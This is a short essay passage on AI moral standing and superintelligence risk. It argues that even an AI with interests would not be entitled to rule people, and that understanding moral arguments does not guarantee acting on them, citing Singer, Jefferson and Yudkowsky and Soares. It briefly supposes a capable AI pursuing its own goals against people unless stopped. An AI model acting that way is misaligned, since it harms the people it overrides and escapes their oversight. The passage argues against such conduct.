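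The same principle would protect AIs that have interests, and Yudkowsky and Soares would accept this. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than…*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they care about non-human minds too, and that their opposition to superintelligence doesn't come from loyalty to their own species. But moral standing wouldn't entitle an AI to rule people, any more than it entitled Newton to.

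These philosophers disagree about why people matter, but none of them thinks people would matter less because something else could do their jobs. That concerns what people are owed, whereas how a more capable agent would treat them depends on its goals and on what others can stop it from doing. A sufficiently intelligent AI might well understand the moral arguments better than any philosopher, and some people hope it would then do the right thing, but understanding an argument doesn't guarantee acting on it. Singer's book has persuaded many readers since 1975, yet people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, several times as many as in 1975.

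Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed fewer than a dozen. Slavery in Virginia ended in 1865, when its defenders lost the Civil War.
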